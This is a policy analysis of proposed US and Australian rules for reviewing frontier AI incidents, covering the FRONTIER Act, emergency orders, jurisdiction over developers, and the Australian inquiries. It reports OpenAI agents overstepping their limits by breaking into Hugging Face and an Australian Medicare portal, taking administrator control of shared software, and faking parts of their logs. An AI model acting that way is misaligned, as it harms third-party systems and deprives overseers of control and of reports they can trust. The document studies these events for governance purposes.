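- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework.
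- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence.

The FRONTIER Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft;
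- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill sets at the same level of casualties and damage as SB 53;
- loss of control of a frontier model;
- a model's deception of its developer, on much the same terms as in SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents is similar to California's. The one large difference is that California's SB 53 counts stolen weights and loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, while the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. The bill also calls for reports to state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so reporting is clearly meant to cover models that have not been released to the public.

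A developer would have 72 hours to report, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The sponsors' June draft had allowed 15 days for an ordinary report.

The 72-hour rule might have made a difference in July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, so it would have had to report by July 23 at the latest. But on July 5 its staff had found that agents had taken administrator-level control of shared software. If that counts as loss of control, its report would have been due by July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that it regained control by taking the software offline. The bill does not define "loss of control", so either reading could be right.

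Under the bill, Hugging Face could also have filed a report, because the confidential reporting system would be open to the public. European law gives victims of an attack no comparable way to report it. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but reviewing a victim's report would be optional.

Very little of this would reach other developers. From 2028 the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president an annual report with only "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. A competitor might learn that developers lost control of models four times in a year, but not how, and nobody can use a total as a precedent. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the individual incident reports and could sue a developer that breaks the reporting rules. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

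Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, called the July breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But under the bill, the government's annual report would not name the company or describe the attack.

### How a licensed verifier would work

An IVO would assess whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough, and would report at least every six months. The developer would have to give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security precautions to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its work. These terms would put an IVO in a much better starting position than METR and Redwood had.

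If an IVO finds a weakness, it recommends corrective action. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. A developer that skips these steps faces the same $1 million daily penalty.

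The FRONTIER Act sets no penalty for a developer that completes every step and then declines to make the recommended change. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on the circumstances "mandating corrective action", so some recommendations might become compulsory later. For now they are not binding, though a developer that declines may be embarrassed by a signed opinion that its response is inadequate. The developer must publish its regular assessment reports, with redactions, and officials can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seems too broad.

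The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident. This power would have allowed the Under Secretary to send an IVO into OpenAI within days in July. But the bill does not require an extra assessment after any incident, and it describes the purpose as monitoring "significant changes in risk", which is forward-looking. An IVO could therefore assess OpenAI's new safeguards well without establishing why the old ones failed. It is also unclear whether the developer would have to publish the extra report, because the duty to publish refers to the regular ones.

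IVOs would also apply an unusual standard. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), they would judge developers by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Safety assessors would have to estimate a product's benefits, and two honest assessors could disagree widely about those, so consistent findings would be hard to get.

The developer hires its own IVO, which could compromise the IVO's independence, and the bill tries to counteract this in several ways. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. It loses the licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to recommend more than is necessary. Congress's own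 auditors would report each year on whether IVOs are independent. However, a licensed IVO would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

Capacity may be the harder problem. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing groups lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews. He was discussing pre-release tests, but investigating a breach could also require classified information.

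### Emergency orders

The only part of the FRONTIER Act that lets an official order a developer to stop is its section on emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The process would run as follows:

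1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days and is renewable on fresh findings.
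4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to up to ten years in prison. These would be the strongest powers over an AI developer in any of the American proposals. Unlike Europe's power to withdraw a product, they would also apply to unreleased models.

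The Secretary must also publish each final order, including its factual basis, and explain any redactions. These published orders are the closest thing in the FRONTIER Act to a body of precedent. Provisional orders go to Congress within three days, but the bill does not require their publication. If a developer repairs the fault within 45 days, as it has reason to do, the Secretary may never issue a final order and the public may never see the reasoning.

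Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary alone could therefore stop a developer from using its best model for six weeks. That is a serious power to give one official, although a court that took six weeks to decide might be useless in an emergency.

The threshold for an order is very high, and nothing publicly known about the Hugging Face attack clearly shows a present or impending risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The Secretary also serves in the president's cabinet, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. The Secretary may therefore not issue an order when doing so would be politically awkward.

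### The fight over state law

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. That would probably displace the reporting duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although lawyers could argue over whether the word "new" exempts laws already in force. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

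Supporters want a single rulebook. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

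In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the bill's override of state laws and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, calls the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. This objection is sound because the override has no delayed start date, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting system. For half a year, a developer might have no working system to report to.

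Trahan has since moved towards the critics' position. On November 19 she published an outline that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one and leave stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her new version would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte has not signed on to it.

### Narrower bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

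The sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the bill, but the bill would probably not cover it. A reportable incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system that the company offers to others. The July attack began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased prototype. Several safety groups back the bill anyway, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. A shutdown power could still matter for an incident involving a product with millions of users.

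The Kill Switch Act also conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both bills, a Homeland Security shutdown order based on such a risk would be unenforceable unless the Kill Switch Act expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

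Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give the government information, but its published description includes no investigation or power to order repairs. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a requirement to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days and, in the gravest cases, to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. Reportable events include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, so the bill might have covered the July agents, which faked parts of their logs.

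Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says it would require incident reports and regular reviews by registered evaluators. The government could halt a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval first makes the decision more independent, and judges normally give reasons. The requirement also gives the developer time to argue its case while the model keeps running.

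### Proposals outside Congress

GovAI's call for mandatory independent investigation goes further than any of these bills. The ROOT CAUSE board would vote on whether to investigate each case, and the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary decide whether to require an assessment after an incident. GovAI's proposal would remove that discretion for the worst cases, but it would also give investigators more work.

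Another approach is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies before an incident occurs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to it unilaterally and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could observe an incident as it happened instead of reconstructing it from transcripts weeks later, but would still be there at the company's invitation, as OpenAI's outside assessors are under their November agreements.

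The White House accord of September 29 similarly relies on auditors. AP reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, and that it did not rule out future regulation. An external auditor may find weaknesses before they cause an incident. Nat Purser of AVERI, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If an auditor in a voluntary scheme cannot follow what a model is doing, they have no power to demand better evidence.

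Lawfare, a site on law and national security, has published a proposal for a court inside an AI laboratory. The court would interpret the rules a model is supposed to follow and would not review incidents.

### Will any of this become law?

No bill described here had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act had gone to two House committees and the AI Kill Switch Act to one. The next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and Lieu wants his bill passed before then. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed.

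The proposals would start again in a Congress more favorable to them. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, an override would require as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain. More proposals are coming, including one from three House members of both parties, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

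### Which proposals combine the three functions?

| Proposal | Trigger | Power to compel evidence | Power to order changes | Independence | Publication | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Major cybersecurity incidents; also studies near misses | Subpoena | None | Five members; Senate confirmation | Findings and recommendations | Introduced in the Senate |
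| ROOT CAUSE Act | Major cyber incidents, by majority vote | No subpoena reported | None | Inside CISA | Selection criteria; no duty to publish findings reported | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act: IVOs | Regular assessments; extra ones at the Under Secretary's request | Access to records, staff and systems | Recommendations | Licensed by government, hired by the developer | Redacted regular reports | In two House committees |
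| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Mainly through IVO reports | Suspension or restriction, with court review | Cabinet member | Final orders with reasons | In two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incidents outside structured testing | Incident reports | Slowdown or shutdown | Government department | None reported | In a House committee |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities and incidents | Incident reports | None reported | Government department | Notice to Congress in grave cases | Introduced in the House |
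| Anthropic's draft | Regular reviews; near-term catastrophic risk | Reviews and incident reports | Only through a federal judge | Registered evaluators; a judge decides on a halt | Reports on new models | Private draft |
| White House accord | Scheduled audits | By agreement | None | Auditor hired by the company | No duty reported | Voluntary; in progress |

Only the FRONTIER Act contains a version of all three functions. An IVO could examine a developer after an incident, the Secretary could issue an order, and the public could read the reasons for a final order. But the IVO would not have to explain the incident, and the Secretary could act only against an imminent catastrophe. The best-known incidents of 2026 were serious enough to investigate but probably not dangerous enough for an emergency order.

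Passing Markey's bill alongside the FRONTIER Act would supply a proper investigator. The board could establish why OpenAI let the run continue in June and recommend a rule for stopping such runs, but OpenAI could decline to adopt it. To make such recommendations binding, Congress would have to let some authority order compliance without first finding that a catastrophe is imminent. The Under Secretary's future rules on mandatory corrective action might provide that power over very large developers, but the FRONTIER Act leaves their content almost entirely open.

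## How could a review body gain jurisdiction over a developer?

A review body could gain jurisdiction over a frontier developer through a statute in the developer's home state, a condition of selling in a particular market, a licence to develop, or the developer's own consent. A home-state statute reaches furthest because most of the developer's staff and records are in that state, and moving them abroad would be much harder than answering an investigator's questions. Consent is the quickest to arrange, but also the easiest for a developer to withdraw.

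Gaining jurisdiction over a developer is hardest for governments outside the United States. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia's parliament had no way to make OpenAI's chief executive appear before it to answer for the break-in.

### The Medicare portal incident

On June 18, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

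The agent found that it could make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. It also viewed non-public aggregate statistics, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor."

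OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented it by August 12 but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10, when it emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on September 15, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion on September 19.

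Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email. A review body can't review an incident that nobody outside the company knows about, so any route to jurisdiction has to come with a duty to report.

### The four limits

The limits of jurisdiction are person, subject, place and time, and the Medicare incident raises problems with all of them.

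A frontier developer is usually a group of companies, so it may be unclear which one has to answer. A local subsidiary may sell subscriptions and employ a small policy team while the parent company trains the models and keeps the logs. If a review body could give orders only to the subsidiary, the subsidiary might truthfully reply that it had no records. On September 16 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI's Australian team to learn more about what the agent had done. It then helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for the following week.

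The law would therefore have to cover the whole group. California's SB 53 does a little of this by counting affiliates' revenue towards its threshold for a large developer. EU competition law goes further and treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking, so the Commission can fine the parent for what a subsidiary did. For incident review, a useful rule would require any company in the group to produce records that another holds. The law would also have to settle when a developer is responsible for an agent that a customer runs. That question did not arise in the Medicare case, because OpenAI both built and ran the agent.

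The subject limit determines which activities a body can review. The Medicare agent was not a product, so a body with jurisdiction only over products could not have reviewed it. Britain has the same problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in British safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* adds that the MPs want new safeguards to apply during development. The simplest solution is to define the subject by the event, so that the body could review an agent that enters somebody else's computer without permission, whether or not the model behind it was on sale.

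Jurisdiction based on place is harder to establish because the developer was in San Francisco, the portal belonged to the Australian government, and the agent could have been running on servers almost anywhere. International law generally allows a state to apply its law to conduct abroad that has effects on its own territory, and Australia's Criminal Code does this for computer offences. But a state may not send its police or inspectors into another country without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, stated that rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927. Australia could therefore claim the right to judge the intrusion, but it had no right to search the places where most of the evidence was held.

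Even the date of the incident depends on location. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was late morning on June 18 in San Francisco.

Limits on jurisdiction over past incidents matter most when a review body is new. Investigating an old incident rarely raises legal problems, but punishing it under a new law usually does. The US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both bar retroactive criminal punishment. An order to change how a company tests its models is easier to justify because it governs future conduct, even if it relies on old evidence. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the June intrusion, although the planned legislation may cover similar incidents in future.

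Developers may also find incidents long after they happen. Up to 55 days passed before the Medicare intrusion appeared in OpenAI's internal records, and another 29 before the victim learned of it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. A body that opened in January 2027 with power only over new incidents could not examine anything that review found. A better law would let the body investigate earlier incidents, start the reporting deadline when the developer discovers an incident, and penalize only conduct after the law took effect.

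### A statute in the home state

A state may regulate the companies and people on its territory, and its courts can punish those who ignore an order. A statute in the developer's home state could let an investigator demand logs from the parent company and question the engineers who ran the relevant test, even if the model was only used internally. The legislature could also extend the statute to incidents with foreign victims. The FTC's governing statute, for example, already covers some unfair practices that harm people abroad if material conduct took place in the United States.

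Congress could cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI with one law. Britain also has some leverage, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. An American law would have much less power over a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, whose staff and records are in China.

A developer could try to avoid a review body's jurisdiction by relocating, but changing its legal address would not be enough under a statute that covers anyone who trains frontier models in the country or directs the training from there. Such a change is easy, but it only affects which state's company law applies. When Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's pay package, its factories stayed where they were.

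To escape a federal law, a developer would have to move its researchers, its management and much of its computing power. Researchers are probably the hardest to move, because many could easily find work at a competitor nearby. Computing power is concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the country held about three-quarters of the computing performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers, against about 15% for China. A developer that built a replacement abroad might need American permission to export the chips. American developers already use foreign data centres, so a well-drafted statute should apply to whoever controls the work, wherever the servers are.

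A developer's threat to leave the United States is therefore not credible at present. Leaving California is more plausible, but a company that kept its San Francisco researchers would still have people and records within the state's jurisdiction.

A developer that dislikes a state's review body can lobby the governor for a veto or ask Congress to override the state, as the FRONTIER Act would do for much of SB 53. Getting the law changed costs less than relocating and is a much bigger threat to a home-state body. The home state may also have little interest in using its power. If the victim is a foreign health agency and the developer is a national champion, officials may prefer a quiet apology to an investigation.

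### A condition of market access

A state can set conditions for selling in its market even when the developer is based elsewhere. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a provider from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative gives the regulator a local contact, but the regulator's leverage comes mainly from its power over the company's EU sales.

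Australia plans to take the same route. On November 10 the government said it would create an AI safety regulator and require companies to accept independent checks of their models and report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refuse. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

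A developer could respond by withholding its product, as Meta did in 2024 when it said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, made changes, and reopened it about four weeks later. Money may partly explain why OpenAI came back while Meta kept its models out. Meta was giving its models away, so it lost little direct revenue, while OpenAI was shutting out users of its main product.

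A developer's threat to withhold a product is also more credible in a smaller market. The EU has about 450 million people and Australia fewer than 30 million. A developer might give up Australian sales to avoid an expensive inspection, especially if it feared that other countries would copy the rule. There is little sign of that so far. OpenAI sent a senior executive to Sydney to apologise, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that it was setting up a local taskforce on the risks.

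Using a model only internally is a better way for a developer to avoid jurisdiction. The developer can keep selling last year's model in Australia while it tests a more dangerous one in its home country. It loses nothing unless it would otherwise have released the new model. If the law applies only to models on the market, it does not cover the internal one.

A law could attach the duty to the company by requiring anyone who sells a frontier model in the country to report serious incidents involving any of its models, released or not. A developer could escape the duty only by leaving that market. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a related argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), proposing that regulation should depend on features of the company, such as its spending on AI research, instead of on the computing power behind a particular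 model.

Inspection would still be difficult. In its final report, the Australian parliament's joint committee on AI calls for evaluators inside AI laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Laboratories that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of government AI safety institutes. This is sensible, since Australia can't station inspectors in San Francisco alone. But the British institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, so an Australian requirement that relied on the institute would also need the developer's consent. Australia could refuse market access to a company that withheld consent, if it were willing to lose the product.

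### Registration or a licence to develop

Under a licensing law, nobody may train or run a sufficiently powerful model without permission. The licence can require the holder to keep logs, report incidents, admit investigators and obey the review body's decisions. Under registration, which is milder, a developer tells the government that it exists and what it is building, so the review body at least knows whom to supervise.

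The idea has had support inside the industry. Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. The regulator that the British MPs propose would have some of a licensing agency's powers, because it could pause high-risk training and testing and block a model's deployment. A licensing agency has authority over a developer before it has a product or an incident, and can threaten to suspend its licence without having to win a long lawsuit.

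The main objection to licensing is that it lets a government decide who may develop AI. The government could use that power against companies it dislikes, and established developers could handle the paperwork more easily than new ones. A narrow licence, with published conditions and a right of appeal to a court, would reduce these dangers but not remove them.

Australia's proposals use licensing in a limited way. In October the joint committee recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report also recommends licences for facilities such as large data centres, under standards for power, water and location. Neither proposal would have covered the Medicare agent if it was running on American servers. A developer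 that disliked the conditions could also train its models in another country.

A developer could also try to stay below the threshold. SB 53 counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run, so splitting the work into stages does not help. Capable models can still fall well below the threshold. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, released in late 2024, imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for its main training run, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold. A fixed threshold will miss more such models as training methods improve. The EU partly solves this by letting the Commission designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's own threshold.

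Today's leading developers are unlikely to stay below the computing threshold to avoid a licence, because they compete by using more computing power than their rivals. A company just behind them could more realistically do so.

A developer could also try to avoid jurisdiction by working through a second entity. One company might train a model and hand it to another for risky tests, so that the licence holder is not the one running them. If the companies share an owner, a rule about affiliates would cover this fairly easily. An independent contractor is harder to cover, because the law would have to base jurisdiction on control over the model and make both companies answerable. OpenAI or Google might not use such an arrangement, since the contractor would need access to their most valuable secrets, but a developer with less to protect might.

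### Consent

A developer can agree to outside review by contract, by signing a code, or by writing it into its own charter. Consent can give reviewers more access than any existing law. METR and Redwood read an internal model's reasoning because OpenAI let them, when no regulator had clearly established a right to read it. But the developer decides what it agrees to, and it can decline to sign, leave when the agreement ends, or amend its charter.

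In July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU's Code of Practice, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Refusing freed Meta from the Code's own commitments, including its reporting deadlines, which are set in days. But the Act applied whether or not Meta signed. For any model with systemic risk on the European market, it still required Meta to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must also show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

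Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A new version removed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company had a reasonable argument, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others carry on. But an outside body would most need the promise to hold under competitive pressure, and no regulator had to approve the change. Even SB 53 lets a large developer rewrite the safety framework it has to follow, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

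A government can encourage developers to consent to review by offering them a benefit in return. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. A developer could leave but would lose the protection.

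California's SB 813 began as a version of this idea. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The signed law keeps Ball's bargain only if certification still brings that defence. Without it, a developer would have little reason to accept inspection unless customers or insurers asked for a certificate.

Even the full bargain might not help with incidents like the Medicare intrusion. Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, but in that incident OpenAI's own agent caused the damage during OpenAI's own test, with no customer involved. A certifier could require better testing practices as part of the bargain, but the developer would be protected only against lawsuits over customer misuse.

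Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to make a company's consent to outside review last. Meta set it up in 2020 to review content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. It pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes a decision, but it decides whether to add more.

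Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a decision on a particular piece of content unless doing so could break the law. Earlier decisions have precedential value in similar cases. Meta must also consider the board's policy recommendations and advisory opinions and respond to them publicly, but it does not have to follow them.

This leaves Meta in control of the rules that the board applies. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful content and announced the end of third-party fact-checking in the United States. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and outside its regular procedure. The board can order Meta to restore a post, but it could not reverse these changes.

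An AI developer could copy Meta's trust and charter fairly easily. A board might then make binding decisions about whether a suspended test could resume, but only advise on the company's testing policy. However, Meta can restore a post with almost no effort, while an AI developer could lose months of work by stopping a training run. A developer would therefore probably insist on a narrower charter than Meta's, or on the right to end the arrangement. Large customers could press developers to accept review and stay in it. If a government refused to buy from any developer that had not accepted outside review, a developer that left would lose a contract as well as some goodwill.

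### Who could have compelled evidence about the Medicare agent?

Several authorities had some power to demand evidence, and each had a practical or legal obstacle.

| Authority | What it could demand | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Australian parliamentary committees | Testimony and documents from people in Australia | OpenAI's leaders and security team were in the United States |
| Australian Federal Police | Evidence in Australia under warrant; evidence abroad with American help | No formal report of a crime |
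| FTC | Documents and testimony from OpenAI | The inquiry must concern a possible unfair or deceptive practice |
| US federal prosecutors | Records and witnesses through a grand jury | Computer-crime law generally requires intent |
| Congress | Testimony and documents by subpoena | A committee has to choose to issue one |
| California's attorney general | Evidence in an investigation under state law | No known harm that fits SB 53's injury or catastrophe categories |
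| European Commission | Information from OpenAI as a provider of models in the EU | An internal agent and an Australian victim |

The home-state route had the strongest legal basis. American authorities could have reached the people and logs in San Francisco, and SB 53 covers internal models. But nothing published about the Medicare intrusion suggests that it fell into any category that developers must report under California law. The FTC and Congress could have asked questions even if the developer had no duty to report, but only after they knew about the incident and decided it deserved their time.

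Market access gave Australia very little leverage because it had not yet attached any conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Europe did have conditions, but the Commission would have had a weak case because the AI Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market, and this intrusion happened outside Europe. The Commission could still have asked whether the same weakness in OpenAI's testing threatened Europeans.

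No licensing system covered the agent. If one had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI's deadline, counting from August 12, would have been August 15. OpenAI sent the email 26 days after that.

The remaining route is the developer's consent. Australia found out about the incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it. KBC quotes Kwon saying that OpenAI had been trying to "come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions." The company had delayed notifying victims because it wanted to understand the facts first. Kwon told the committee that this was a mistake and that OpenAI would now notify victims even with partial information. When another OpenAI agent hacked into a system in New South Wales around the end of September, the company told the state government within 48 hours. This is a real improvement, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI could reverse it at any time.

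The criminal route stopped early. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and the government's taskforce was to consider whether an offence had occurred, but the federal police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government was itself the victim, so the lack of a report was partly its own choice. HeadTopics describes the agent as breaking no current law, although no court appears to have ruled on that. The difficulty is probably intent, since computer offences generally depend on what a person meant to do, and nobody has alleged that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter the portal. A review for the government has since suggested making it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model.

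American law also lets foreign investigators ask a federal court to order a person or company in its district to give evidence. The evidence must be for use in a foreign or international tribunal, which can include a criminal investigation before any charge. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court applied this law to a competition investigation by the European Commission, partly because the Commission could issue a decision that courts would then review. A public review body that issued binding decisions would therefore have a much better claim to this help than a parliamentary committee that only makes recommendations, which would probably not qualify. Even if a request qualifies, the judge may refuse it.

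### What the Australian inquiries obtained

The Australian Senate's inquiry into AI and data centres, chaired by the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in writing to appear in Canberra on October 1. Neither agreed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reports that both companies blamed the short notice and that Anthropic asked for another date. iXBT.com's *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026) adds that the committee could not compel company leaders outside Australia to attend.

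OpenAI in effect chose both its witness and its forum when it sent Kwon to the separate joint committee on AI, in Sydney on October 6. That committee, unlike the Senate inquiry, had not asked either chief executive to appear (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*).

The committee still learned a fair amount. Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm if they use the internet improperly. He also said the company knew of no further incidents involving Australian websites. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

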